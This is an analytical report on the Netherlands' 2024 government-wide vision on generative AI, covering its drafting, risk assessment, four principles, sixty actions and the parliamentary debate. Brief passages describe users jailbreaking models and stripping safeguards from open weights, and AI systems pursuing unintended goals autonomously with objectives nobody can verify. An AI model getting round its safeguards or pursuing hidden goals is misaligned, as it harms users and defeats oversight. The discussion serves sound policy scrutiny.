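# The Netherlands' 2024 government-wide vision on generative AI

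## How the vision came about and how it judged generative AI (April 2023 to January 2024)

On 18 January 2024 the Dutch cabinet sent the House of Representatives a policy document of about fifty pages on generative AI, the kind of artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code. The Dutch original is titled *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*, and the official translation is *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*. Three cabinet members signed the covering letter, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024): Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digital affairs; Micky Adriaansens, minister of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy; and Robbert Dijkgraaf, minister of Education, Culture and Science.

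The Netherlands was among the first EU member states to present a vision on generative AI, according to the OECD's *Vision on Generative AI* (2025). The Dutch contact point submitted this entry to a register of national AI policies. The vision was non-binding, according to the entry, and created no rights or duties. It mattered because it gave all ministries one account of the technology and its dangers, from which the cabinet derived four principles and a list of measures.

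### From motion to Council of Ministers

In a parliamentary motion, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (2023), Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66 and Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD asked the government for an integrated vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products. Both parties were liberal members of the governing coalition. The two members argued that useful applications for government work were already on the market, that using them carried risks, especially inside government, and that an earlier motion had covered only education. The House adopted the motion on 4 April 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Only Groep Van Haga, a small right-wing splinter group, voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023).

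The House adopted a companion motion on the same day and by the same majority. In *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked for an inventory of the harm that AI could do to Dutch society. In the Dutch text of the vision, the cabinet calls its chapter on impact a partial answer to that request. This passage is missing from the English edition.

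Work on the vision began in May 2023. Between June and November, officials held sessions with people from public administration, mobility, healthcare, employment and the economy. ECP, a Dutch platform for the information society, organised autumn meetings on ethical dilemmas with the media, higher education, healthcare and the police. The Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private association, helped set up sessions with ordinary residents. A sounding board provided outside views, with members from the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV, the employers' organisation VNO-NCW, the police, the Social and Economic Council, the AI coalition, a platform of chief information officers, and the associations of provinces and municipalities. No university or AI developer was a member in its own right.

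On 6 September, members of the cabinet discussed generative AI at the Catshuis, the prime minister's official residence. They considered how the Netherlands could position itself as a responsible testing ground, and saw a chance to make a difference on responsible military AI, the subject of an international summit the Dutch had hosted in The Hague that February.

In December Van Huffelen reported on a quick scan of eight central government organisations in the Government of the Netherlands' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). The scan found that many officials were experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT before the vision was finished, though participation was voluntary and the sample small. Under a provisional rule she set, central government organisations could not in principle use such tools without a contract where they risked breaking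 the law, unless provider and user could show that they complied with it. She called this a framework for use and denied that it was a categorical ban.

The cabinet turned to the Rathenau Institute, a publicly funded body that studies the social effects of technology, for an independent analysis. The institute's *Generatieve AI* (2023), published in December, concluded that generative AI amplifies the existing risks of a digital society and adds new ones. It found that a common thread was the effect on democracy, both on public debate and on society's ability to steer a technology that a few companies control. The vision's drafters borrowed a good deal from the report, including the three roles under which they grouped the opportunities, but they acknowledged this only in a footnote to the Dutch edition.

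In the Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, research coordinator Linda Kool urged politicians to act at once, but added that policies take time to have an effect. Until then, she said, every citizen and organisation had to ask whether they could use the technology responsibly. The cabinet took a different tone, committing itself to promoting responsible experiments across all sectors.

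The Government of the Netherlands' internal paper *Beslisnota overheidsbrede visie op generatieve AI* (2024) records the last steps. Three committees of officials reviewed the text on 23 November, 6 December and 20 December 2023, and the Council of Ministers discussed it on 12 January 2024.

On 8 December, between the second and third of those committee meetings, negotiators in Brussels reached provisional agreement on the AI Act, the European regulation that the cabinet treated as its main legal basis. The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices and sets heavy requirements for systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment and law enforcement. Providers of generative systems must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and support many applications, must give technical documentation to the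 companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also manage risks, monitor serious incidents and evaluate their models. A new AI Office within the European Commission would enforce the rules for models. In January 2024 the Act still needed formal approval. Once it was in force, the first bans would apply after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve, and those for high-risk systems after 24 or 36.

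A caretaker cabinet sent the vision to parliament. Mark Rutte's fourth coalition had fallen in July 2023 over asylum policy, and the parties had not yet formed a successor after the November election. A Dutch caretaker cabinet keeps its legal powers, but by convention it handles current business and avoids contested new policy, and the House can shelve a subject by declaring it controversial. The government therefore wrote in a footnote to the covering letter that decisions on the possible new measures it was still exploring, and on their funding, might fall to the next cabinet.

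### Trends, growth figures and AGI

The Government of the Netherlands described three phases in making a generative model. In pre-training, developers feed the model large amounts of data, and it learns patterns in them. In fine-tuning, they train it to follow instructions and give socially acceptable answers, often by having people rate its output. They then release it and can run enough copies to serve thousands or millions of users at once.

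The cabinet saw five trends in generative AI. Models were becoming more skilled, and the current generation could help with programming, which the previous one could barely do. Developers were adding guard rails, or safety measures on the exchange between model and user, but users could still get round some of these fairly easily and models still regularly produced false statements. Models were increasingly able to handle text, sound and images together. They were also becoming more independent, able to link digital tools, use them in sequence, and plan and carry out tasks. Finally, because large models need so much computing power, developers were looking for smaller and cheaper ones that performed almost as well.

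Two growth figures support this picture, both from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The computing power that developers use to train generative models was rising fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency, roughly the amount of performance that a developer gets out of a given amount of computing, was rising 2.5-fold a year. The cabinet spoke of "stacked exponential growth" but did not work out the sum, which is striking:

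4 × 2.5 = 10 in one year, and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 in three years.

The thousandfold increase combines a factor of 64 from more computing with a factor of nearly 16 from better methods. It measures effective input, and a thousand times the input does not make a model a thousand times as able. The cabinet offered no way to convert input into ability. It concluded only that scaling would continue for some years and that models would become "much more proficient".

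That expectation has held. The vision illustrated the autonomy of 2023 models with the examples of explaining a bicycle repair from a photograph and booking an airline ticket. By late 2026, AI agents were carrying out much longer tasks than these on their own.

The vision mentions another accelerator of AI progress only in an appendix. According to the appendix, developers who run out of existing data can have AI generate new training material, and better AI then produces better material, which in turn produces better AI. Two pages later, the glossary defines "model collapse" as the deterioration of a model's output when its training data contain AI-generated text. The cabinet did not connect the two, so it is unclear whether it expected the loop to speed up progress or hinder it.

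The vision devotes one paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The cabinet defined AGI as technology that shows intelligence across a wide range of domains and performs in them at or above human level. The glossary gives reasoning, planning and learning as examples of those domains. For this definition the cabinet cited an article on early Twitter reactions to ChatGPT, which is a weak source for such an important term. It then asked whether ever more capable systems mean that the world is heading towards AGI, but answered only about the present, saying there was no scientific consensus that one could speak of AGI to date. It gave no date or probability, although the growth figures appear just above. The cabinet did consider it certain that great powers and technology companies were investing heavily and competing with each other, and that Dutch and other EU companies were not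 taking part because they lacked the means.

### Opportunities in three roles

The cabinet described generative AI as a production tool that writes, summarises, draws, composes and programs. It said factories could use it to generate many design alternatives quickly, small firms could get financial and legal analysis they could not otherwise afford, and public bodies could adapt their letters to the reader's level of language. It also reported signs that AI helps less experienced workers keep up with experienced colleagues, citing a working paper by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond.

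In its second role, as a learning tool, generative AI translates, explains a fuse box or a difficult text in as many ways as the user likes, writes practice questions and adapts lessons to the pupil. In its third role, as a problem solver, it can speed up the search for medicines and battery materials, advise on cancer treatment, help shipping companies monitor their emissions, and support military planning and the defence of computer networks.

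Much of this is phrased as what the technology "can" do, and the evidence is uneven. To support the claim that generative AI can raise productivity across the economy, the drafters cited a magazine article from June 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, and their source on wargaming dates from 2019. Several examples, such as predicting which students will fall behind or spotting anomalies in a network, are tasks that more specialised AI had long performed, although the cabinet had said at the outset that its subject was generative AI, not such systems. The list is therefore better read as a survey of what AI in general might do than as a measure of what the new models had added.

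The cabinet wrote that whether a capability becomes an opportunity or a risk depends on the specific development, the application, and the user's intentions or expertise. This supports a policy of direction and supervision because it implies that people can influence the outcome. It is less helpful for judging a particular capability, which can be both an opportunity and a risk at once. Skill in designing molecules, for example, may help one laboratory find a medicine and another group make a poison. Other harms on the cabinet's list, including energy demand, dependence on a few suppliers and the loss of practised skills, can arise even when millions of people use the technology competently and with good intentions.

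### Risks to citizens, markets and work

The first risk listed for individual citizens is discrimination. Models pick up bias from their training data, and because few people can see how the models work, the effects can stay hidden for a long time. The next risks are to privacy and copyright, because developers collect much of their data by scraping the internet, often without disclosing what they took. The cabinet also repeated the Rathenau Institute's finding that a system can infer a person's mood or thoughts from a conversation, which could be used to manipulate that person. People who leave creative work, critical reflection or intimate conversation to machines may also become less able to do these things themselves.

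The second group concerns dependence and market power. Most of the generative AI in use in the Netherlands came from a handful of American companies that had the data, computing power and staff. Economies of scale strengthen their lead, and these companies can build the technology into services that customers already use. The cabinet saw the problem mainly in the market for underlying models and thought there were many openings for application developers. It expected higher prices, less choice and unfair trading practices if newcomers could not enter the market, and noted that market power often leads to political influence. The Netherlands has one unusual strength in that it supplies nearly all the lithography machines used to make the most advanced AI chips.

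The covering letter gives a more worrying picture of employment than the vision does. In the English version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024), the ministers warned that generative AI can lead to unemployment "both in the short and long term". In the vision, they wrote that most economists expect no fall in total employment. Both statements can be true, because an economy can create as many jobs as it loses while a dismissed translator or legal assistant fails to get any of the new ones. The vision describes such a course, with unemployment rising in the short term, wages falling temporarily if jobs disappear fast, and, in the medium term, long-lasting unemployment among workers who cannot or will not switch to other work.

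The vision also bases its reassurance on history, citing a 2015 article by the economist David Autor on earlier automation for the long-run balance between lost and new jobs. Yet it stresses that generative AI differs from earlier waves because it reaches highly skilled and well-paid work. The chapter does not consider what would happen if AI systems came to match people across most domains, which is how the cabinet defines AGI. In that case, it is far from clear that displaced workers would find new tasks in which they still had the advantage.

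Two mistranslations make this part unclear in English. The English version refers to the "low availability" of generative AI affecting the speed of automation, but the Government of the Netherlands used the Dutch word *laagdrempelige*, meaning that it is easy to get. The English version also describes tasks as becoming "more entrenched", when the Dutch describes them as becoming poorer in content.

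### Risks to society

The cabinet counted six challenges for society as a whole. The first is inequality, if only a few people and "superstar firms" benefit.

The second is energy. The Government of the Netherlands estimated that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model, emitted about 500 tonnes of CO2, and compared this with a thousand cars each driving a thousand kilometres. That comes to 500 grams per kilometre, roughly three times what an ordinary petrol car emits. The government added that newer models could push emissions to tens or even hundreds of megatonnes. Ten megatonnes is twenty thousand times the GPT-3 figure, which makes sense only if it refers to the use of AI worldwide rather than the training of one model.

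The vision's figure for water use is wrong. It states that a chat of 20 to 50 answers takes about 50 milligrams of cooling water, "equivalent to a bottle of water", but 50 milligrams is about one drop, and a half-litre bottle holds ten thousand times as much. The Dutch original contains the same error, so it did not come from the translation. The bottle is the more believable amount, because a single drop would be too little to list as an environmental impact.

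The letter is also more pessimistic about the climate. In the vision, the cabinet called generative AI's current impact relatively limited and weighed it against the technology's potential contribution to sustainability. In the letter, the government wrote that for the time being generative AI was only enlarging the ecological footprint.

The third concern is damage to the supply of reliable information. Generative AI makes convincing deepfakes cheap to produce, and the cabinet cited research in which people struggled to tell synthetic faces from real ones and trusted the synthetic ones more. Labels may not help much. In March 2023, Eliot Higgins, the founder of the research group Bellingcat, posted invented pictures of Donald Trump being arrested. He said he had made them with AI, but thousands of people still shared them. Models also generate falsehoods that nobody intended, and many users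 trust automated answers too much. Authoritarian governments can use the technology to control information and watch their citizens.

The fourth challenge is named after military security, but the text under it is mostly about broader upheaval, namely inequality, rapid change in the labour market, and shifts in economic and military power between states.

The fifth risk was deliberate misuse, which the cabinet expected to grow as models became more capable and more widely available. People could use them to find weaknesses in computer code and then launch large cyberattacks that run without human intervention. Models could also help malicious actors create new viruses. According to a footnote, the necessary biotechnology already exists, and a model could put it within reach of many more people by supplying knowledge or advice on planning and carrying out an attack. The footnote cites Anthropic,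 an AI company that had tested its own models for such dangers. Some misuse was already under way, for instance with WormGPT, a system on the dark web that writes personalised phishing emails. The cabinet also feared a flood of threats and hate speech, which could deter people from serving as politicians, journalists or scientists. Elsewhere it noted that when a developer such as Meta publishes a model's parameters, users can easily remove the safety measures. The chapter on risks does not mention this, although it bears directly on misuse.

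The sixth challenge is "incidents" in the English version and *ongelukken* (accidents) in the Dutch. As models improve, organisations will use them in more complex and more important processes, which makes errors more likely and more serious. A model might, for example, give a wrong result at a crucial point. The cabinet also named a second kind of accident, in which a system does damage while pursuing goals "more or less autonomously". The footnote cites a *New Scientist* article on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Such accidents are hard to prevent because models are black boxes, whose workings even their developers do not understand. In its later discussion of safety, the cabinet added that nobody can verify whether a model has correctly adopted the objectives it was given.

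The vision gives this serious risk one sentence. The trends the cabinet itself described make the risk more pressing, since systems that plan and use tools independently have more room to pursue a wrong goal, and tenfold yearly growth in effective computing leaves little time to find a remedy. The risk also fits poorly with the claim that outcomes depend on the user, because a system can pursue a wrong goal even when its user is skilled and means well. The paragraph ends with the hopeful suggestion that AI might learn to make so many fewer mistakes than people that it would no longer be desirable for people to do such tasks. The cabinet did not explain how anyone could establish this for a system they cannot inspect.

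The vision also did not discuss how bad such an accident could be. The Rathenau Instituut reported on the page presenting its scan, *Generative AI*, that some experts believe computers are becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, while others find this exaggerated or consider prejudice and faulty output more urgent. The cabinet had commissioned the scan and cited it repeatedly, but the vision's chapter on impact omits this dispute.

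## The four principles and six action lines of January 2024

In response to the opportunities and risks it had listed, the cabinet set out four principles for generative AI: it should be developed and applied safely; it should be developed and applied equitably; it should serve human welfare and safeguard human autonomy; and it should contribute to sustainability and prosperity. In the Dutch text, the cabinet called them *streefdoelen*, or aims. It thought that existing AI policy mostly suited generative AI, but that any gaps could have serious consequences. It did not rank the aims or explain which should take priority when two conflict.

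### Safety

The Dutch government divided safety into three tasks: limiting misuse, preventing accidents and limiting systemic risks. It wanted to work on all three at national, European and international levels, because many of the dangers cross borders and the Netherlands cannot remove them alone.

Developers build in safeguards against misuse, but users can still "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that it answers a question it would normally refuse. The cabinet noted that open-source models may be especially vulnerable. It also added dangerous chemicals to its earlier warnings about cyberattacks and viruses. It promised to work within Europe to limit the opportunities for misuse, to encourage techniques that make models harder to misuse, and to invest in national resilience. For resilience, it pointed to its measures on knowledge and skills, under which the intelligence service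 AIVD and the National Cyber Security Centre inform organisations about threats and secure development. These measures mostly concern computer security. The cabinet listed none against biological or chemical misuse, although this was the gravest kind it had named.

The cabinet wanted models to be "intrinsically safe", so that their use does not lead to large-scale accidents, and it expected developers to prevent false or dangerous output. But it admitted that nobody can predict when a model will behave undesirably or verify its objectives. Developers therefore could not prove that a model is intrinsically safe, because a model that passes every test may still pursue an unintended objective in a situation nobody tested.

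The cabinet added that the problem grows when models act or decide on their own, a trend it had elsewhere described as already under way. It promised to argue in bodies such as the OECD and the UN for rules on the safety and interpretability of models, and to encourage research into responsible and transparent AI. The matching entry in its tables commits the state to invest in such research, but gives no amount or end date and puts no single ministry in charge. The cabinet did not advise organisations against giving autonomous models important tasks before someone can check them.

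Systemic risks are broad upheavals in society, the economy and the balance of power between states. The cabinet considered them too diffuse for targeted measures and promised research, monitoring and cooperation with like-minded countries. It wrote that such effects should not simply "befall us", as had happened with social media. Monitoring can prevent that only if someone decides in advance how to respond to warning signs.

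### "Open source, unless"

The passage on accidents also contains a rule on open-source models, whose developers publish the code and sometimes other components. When the government buys or develops AI, it follows the principle "open source, unless", which means it chooses open source unless there is a reason not to. The government argued that open models can help with transparency and explainability, but added that transparency must not compromise safety.

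Other parts of the vision weaken the case for this rule. The cabinet had already acknowledged that users can easily remove the safeguards from a model whose parameters are public. In an appendix, it wrote that a model remains a black box even after its developer publishes the code and parameters, and that open source does not automatically bring more transparency or security. But in a footnote to its measures, it called open-source language models transparent without qualification.

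The rule and the danger partly concern different decisions. A ministry that installs a model already available on the internet gives criminals no new power. The danger arises when a developer publishes a capable model, because nobody can recall the copies. The Dutch state would have to decide whether to release such a model only if it had paid for one. Its decision would then depend on the exception introduced by "unless", but the cabinet did not specify what ability or test result would justify keeping a model closed, or who would decide.

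### Equity, welfare and prosperity

Under the principle of equity, the Dutch government asked who is responsible when a model causes harm: the model's developer, the application's developer, the organisation that uses it, or the individual user. It left the question open, citing a lively academic debate. It wanted to apply existing privacy and copyright law to generative AI, consider stricter rules where the law falls short, and ensure supervisors have enough knowledge and capacity.

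The cabinet called discrimination by AI unacceptable and encouraged regular tests for bias, since models can deteriorate over time. It also supported methods such as "constitutional AI", in which developers automatically train a model to follow written principles, and "democratic AI", in which a representative group of people helps develop the model. Its most practical promise was to set conditions on the origin of training data when the government buys AI systems. Equity also covers access to AI, digital skills, a social safety net that can cope with the expected changes, and fair pay for the people who label training data.

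On welfare, the cabinet wanted to encourage medical uses of AI. It thought replacing some forms of human contact with AI might be undesirable, but left the limits to public debate. To protect autonomy, it relied partly on the EU's Digital Services Act, which bans "dark patterns", or interfaces that mislead users. It also wanted workers to keep control over their work.

According to the English edition, far-reaching automation of work processes "must be avoided". In Dutch, the government made the narrower point that such automation should not do too much damage to the humanity and meaning of work. Only the English wording contradicts the fourth principle, under which the cabinet supported models that fully automate tasks "where possible and desirable".

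The fourth principle combines prosperity with sustainability. For prosperity, the cabinet wanted healthy competition between AI developers, higher productivity, better education and research, and Dutch companies that lead in applying the technology. On sustainability, it made one of its firmest promises, that the government would not use generative AI if it causes great harm to people and the planet. But it also wrote that there were no standard methods for measuring AI's impact on the climate. Without such a method or a definition of great harm, officials would have trouble showing that a system was harmful enough to rule out.

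### Sixty actions

The cabinet grouped its measures under six action lines. The first is collaboration, which includes public dialogue, pilots with other public bodies, and diplomacy. The second is for ministries to monitor technical developments and their effects on work, climate and democracy. The third concerns law, especially the introduction of the AI Act. The fourth aims to increase knowledge and skills in government and schools, and to secure talent and computing power. The fifth covers innovation, including Dutch language models and tools for testing AI, and the sixth covers supervision and enforcement.

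Within each action line, the Government of the Netherlands separated actions in progress from new ones. The tables summarise each action and list the principles it serves, its timeline and its owner, usually a ministry. They have no column for the budget, the intended result or a way to measure it. For the AI advisory body, for example, the action is to explore setting up a top-level group of experts that could advise the cabinet. This action serves all four principles, is scheduled for 2023–2024 and belongs to the ministries of the Interior, Economic Affairs and Education.

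| Action line | In progress | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Monitor developments | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Shape and apply law | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Increase knowledge and skills | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Innovate | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Supervise and enforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **27** | **33** | **60** |

The Dutch original has only 59 entries because it lacks a row on building up expertise within government and exploring a knowledge hub there. It also assigns four actions to the Ministry of the Interior that the English edition assigns to Economic Affairs, including the monitor of how public bodies use generative AI. Two Dutch entries have the timeline *n.t.b.* ("to be determined"), which the English edition changes to "Ongoing" in one entry and "N/A" in the other.

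The count of sixty is generous, because some items appear twice and some of the work had begun earlier or would have happened anyway. Supervision of the AI Act appears under both the third and sixth lines, as does the regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's oversight. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had set up its directorate for algorithms in January 2023, before the House asked for a vision, and EU law would require the Netherlands to implement the AI Act even without a vision.

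Of the 33 new actions, nine mainly explore or examine something, such as a national test facility for AI or the advisory body. Another five only encourage something, such as research into AI and civic participation. The other 19 go further, though some are vague, such as staying informed about what future AI systems will be able to do. Of all 60 entries, 35 have an end year. Six entries are assigned to the whole government, so no particular minister answers for them.

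According to a footnote, the cabinet had funding for the actions in progress and for the firm new ones. It had none yet for the possible new policies it was exploring and would submit the results to the next cabinet, so those explorations might lead to no more than a report. The cabinet gave an amount only for the language model GPT-NL, so members of parliament could not tell from the tables what the other actions would cost or whether the money for them was new.

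### From dangerous misuse to audits and model weights

One of the most important actions, listed as in progress under international cooperation, is relevant to both deliberate misuse and loss of control over AI systems. The Netherlands cannot regulate developers abroad on its own, so its government supported audits of advanced models before deployment and rules on making the weights of large models available. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

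The Dutch text is clearer than the English edition. In it, the Government of the Netherlands wrote "we advocate" (*we pleiten voor*), while the English says only that audits "should be advocated". The Dutch text limits the audits to "the most advanced models". Its phrase on weights, *regels voor het beschikbaar stellen van de model weights*, means rules on releasing them. This does not commit the cabinet to a ban on open release or a duty to publish. Such rules could, for instance, allow developers to release weaker models but forbid them to release the most dangerous ones.

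These two checks suit the danger of misuse well. Before deployment the developer still controls the model, so if an auditor finds that it can help someone make a virus, there is time to stop or delay the release. Once the weights are public, the same finding comes too late. Audits protect less against loss of control. Auditors can look for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, but, as the cabinet had conceded, they cannot verify a model's objectives, so audits would reduce this risk without removing it.

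The commitment is weak, and a diplomat could fulfil it with a single speech. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs is responsible for it, and its timeline is "ongoing". The cabinet mentioned that countries were working on guidelines at the UN, but set no date for a proposal. It did not say how capable a model must be to need an audit, who would do the audit, or what would happen if a model failed.

A modest pledge may have been realistic for a small country without a leading AI developer. Yet the cabinet did not discuss using the country's strong position in lithography machines to win support for safety rules. It had set up a Government AI Validation Team of software engineers to build benchmarks and practical tools, for example to detect bias, but gave the team no stated role in auditing the most advanced models.

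### From dependence on American firms to Dutch language models

The second example begins with dependence on a few American companies. In the covering letter, the Government of the Netherlands saw a risk in relying on foreign language models that do not fit European standards and values. In the vision, it argued that catching up would be hard because success depends on scale, and "half a system delivers much less than half the value". The country therefore needed European cooperation to gain a foothold.

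The main national measure was GPT-NL, a language model that three non-profit organisations would build: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and SURF, which runs the national supercomputer. In November 2023 the Ministry of Economic Affairs and the Netherlands Enterprise Agency committed €13.5 million to it. The government wanted GPT-NL to be a transparent alternative to commercial models and to respect data ownership. Partners would be able to contribute data and knowledge and build applications for fields such as healthcare, education and security. The project was to run from 2023 to 2026.

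Several smaller measures had the same purpose. The Open State Foundation was developing a language model based on public government information, with a grant from the Ministry of the Interior. The Ministry of Economic Affairs was exploring joining ALT-EDIC, a consortium of EU countries that makes open language models available and funds new ones. The government would also encourage models for Frisian, Papiamento and sign language. It tackled market power more directly by pressing the EU to bring AI applications under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms.

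Unlike the pledge on audits, GPT-NL had named builders, money, an end date and a product that outsiders could judge. It is much less clear that it could reduce dependence. By the cabinet's own argument about scale, a small model delivers far less than a large one. If the cabinet's growth figure held, the computing power used to train leading models would increase 64-fold over the project's three years, while GPT-NL's budget was fixed at the start. GPT-NL was better suited to public bodies that value the lawful origin of the data above top performance. The Netherlands would still need foreign suppliers for the most capable systems. The cabinet's answer was European cooperation, but apart from shared supercomputers, this was mostly still being explored.

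### A learning approach without targets

The cabinet defended its design as a learning approach. It argued that the technology was changing so fast, and its effects depended on so many technical, economic and social factors, that the government should experiment, watch the results and adjust. In the Dutch text, the cabinet admitted that the listed actions would not be enough. It wanted to review regularly whether new ones were needed, and it promised the House a progress report by the end of 2024.

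This approach has merit because the AI Act was not yet law, and a detailed five-year plan might have been out of date within a year. Pilots are also a sensible way to find out whether AI helps officials write clearer letters, because a failed pilot does little damage and they can learn from it.

A government can learn only if it has something to measure its results against. The cabinet planned a monitor with indicators for 2023–2025, but it would track initiatives and the use of generative AI in the public sector, not whether the country was living up to the four principles. The cabinet set no targets for the number of officials to train or the level of dependence to reach, and it did not specify what level of harm would end a project. Ministers could therefore report that an action had taken place without showing that it had worked.

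The cabinet could have set targets and kept the policy flexible by revising them every year or by tying decisions to events. For example, it could have required a named minister to seek a halt to a model's release if tests showed that the model gave real help with making a biological weapon.

Actions with a deadline and a responsible ministry could also run late. The Ministry of the Interior was to produce in 2023–2024 a guide for public bodies on using generative AI. The government sent it to parliament on 22 April 2025, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Overheidsbreed standpunt generatieve AI* (2025), a page in the Dutch Senate's records.

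The learning approach relies on being able to correct mistakes, as a ministry can with a poor chatbot, so it works worst for the most serious risks. The harm may be irreversible once a developer has published the weights of a model that helps people make a virus, or once an autonomous system has caused a large-scale accident. These dangers call for limits that apply before a model's release, but apart from the obligations in the AI Act, the cabinet only promised to advocate such limits abroad. Yearly reports are also slow for this technology, because with effective computing growing tenfold a year, the first progress report would already have to deal with much stronger systems than those of January 2024.

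## Reactions in the press and questions from parliament (January to June 2024)

### The launch and the sixty percent figure

On 18 January 2024 the Dutch government said in a press release that the Netherlands was one of the first EU member states to present a vision on generative AI. The government named no other country for comparison. The claim is most accurate as State Secretary Van Huffelen worded it in June, when she spoke of a vision specifically about generative AI, since many governments already had a general AI strategy. Volt, a small pro-European party, asked what the cabinet had borrowed from other countries and where its approach differed from theirs. Van Huffelen's only national example was the British AI strategy, which dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and she named no differences.

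In the press release, Van Huffelen cited the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the claim that in developed economies "up to sixty percent of jobs could be affected by AI". For "affected", the Dutch version printed by the trade publication Security Management uses *getroffen*, which is closer to "hit". The IMF had published the figure four days earlier as a measure of exposure, roughly how much of a job consists of tasks that AI can take over or assist with. An exposed worker may lose work to AI or become more productive with it.

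BBB, a farmers' party, asked what share of workers AI would affect and how many would need retraining. In June, five months after the press release, Van Huffelen correctly explained what the figure meant. About 60 percent of jobs in economies like the Dutch one are exposed to AI, she wrote, but more than half of those include tasks that people are not expected to be willing or able to automate. The other exposed jobs, where she saw a higher risk of falling demand and lower wages, therefore make up less than 30 percent of all jobs. She would not estimate how many jobs would disappear, because that also depends on how the technology develops and what employers do with it.

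Much of the trade press republished the release with little change. Security Management ran the Dutch text almost word for word. The start-up news site Silicon Canals did much the same with the English text, including a garbled name, "Faciliteiten Telecast Onderzoek", in which "Telecast" should be *Toegepast* (applied), as in the Dutch. Both repeated that a national investment fund was providing €204.5 million for the AI programme AiNed. Van Huffelen later told parliament that €44 million of this was still conditional.

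The Dutch IT publication Computable summarised the vision and the covering letter. Its only hint of judgement was to call the four principles generalities. In the comments, a reader asked how much tax money the government would throw at its own language model and dismissed the whole thing as worthless twaddle.

The most detailed article was Computer Weekly's *Netherlands formulates vision to address risks of GenAI*, which covered the vision alongside warnings from the Rathenau Institute. The institute had issued those warnings in December, before the vision came out, so they were not a response to it. The article also cited SAP, Accenture and McKinsey, which all sell AI or advice about it. According to the article, the ministers sent the vision to parliament "to make recommendations to the cabinet", although the cabinet had itself adopted the text.

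None of these trade outlets quoted a scientist, a civil-rights group, a union or an employers' organisation on the finished document. Sharper criticism came from people whose work developers use to train models. NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of Dutch news companies, said the cabinet had paid too little attention to the effect on news. The artists' union Kunstenbond published a position paper on generative AI on 8 February. Members of parliament raised both with the government.

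### Opportunities against risks

On 16 February, eight parties in the House's committee for digital affairs submitted written questions, collected in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024). The PVV, the largest party since the November election, sent none. Van Huffelen's replies, which appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), are dated 27 June, more than four months later and days before a new cabinet took office.

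Members of GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint group of the greens and Labour, objected that the vision did not choose clearly between the interests the cabinet had listed. They thought a vision should lay down protection against undesirable use, and they wanted far-reaching regulation of the market first and full use of the opportunities afterwards. Van Huffelen answered that under the AI Act, systems must be safe and respect fundamental rights before they reach the market. She added that companies could use the Act's CE marking as a stamp of quality in their marketing worldwide.

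That reply does not answer the objection. A safety law sets a minimum, and a ministry that meets it still has to decide whether a faster chatbot is worth some loss of privacy. The members had also urged the cabinet to make clearer how it weighed opportunities against risks. Their submitted questions include this request, but the published exchange omits it and contains no answer to it.

In the vision, the cabinet also asked who is responsible when a model causes harm, but left the question open. GroenLinks-PvdA expected the cabinet to have an opinion and asked for the advantages and drawbacks of holding each party involved responsible. Van Huffelen wrote that responsibility should lie with whoever is able to bear it, and described the AI Act's requirements for model makers and for companies that build on their models. Those requirements are duties towards a regulator and do not establish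 which company someone harmed by a chatbot should sue. She did not mention the European product liability rules, then under revision, which do deal with damages.

The same party supported the principle of "open source, unless" but asked when the "unless" applied, and it got a more useful answer this time. Van Huffelen explained that the exception covers cases in which openness reduces a system's safety too much or makes misuse easier, because nobody has central control over changes to an open model. She said officials should consider how robust the model's safeguards are and how much damage misuse could do where they want to use it. The answer made the exception more specific than the vision had, but it still set no threshold and put nobody in charge of applying the exception.

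Volt told the cabinet that, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Scan Generatieve AI* (2023), existing policy did not deal adequately with discrimination, competition, working conditions, safety and disinformation. Van Huffelen objected that the researchers had only called this a "real possibility". She was right about the wording, but the researchers had concluded from that possibility that the cabinet should work out a strategy. They had also asked when a risk of discrimination is low enough to be acceptable, and to whom.

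BBB asked almost the same question about jailbreaking, and also asked at what point the prevention of unwanted output would be good enough. Van Huffelen replied that no watertight method existed, and that an acceptable point was hard to set because nobody knew how the technology would develop. She promised to follow developments closely. This uncertainty does not rule out a provisional limit.

### Jobs, leisure and who gets the gains

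GroenLinks-PvdA asked for the basis of the claim that economists expect no fall in employment. Van Huffelen cited economic theory and research on earlier technologies. She said employment had so far always grown in the end, because new technology creates new tasks and rising prosperity increases demand for labour. The SP, a socialist party, quoted the AI professor Stuart Russell, who had told the newspaper *NRC* that using AI for the work people now do would lead to enormous unemployment. Van Huffelen thought the warning needed some nuance, since AI cannot replace all human work and would only partly take over most of the rest.

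Russell's warning concerns AI that can do the work people do now, while her reply assumes that AI will remain unable to do much of that work. That assumption was defensible for the short and medium term, the period her forecast covered. Like the vision, it leaves out AGI.

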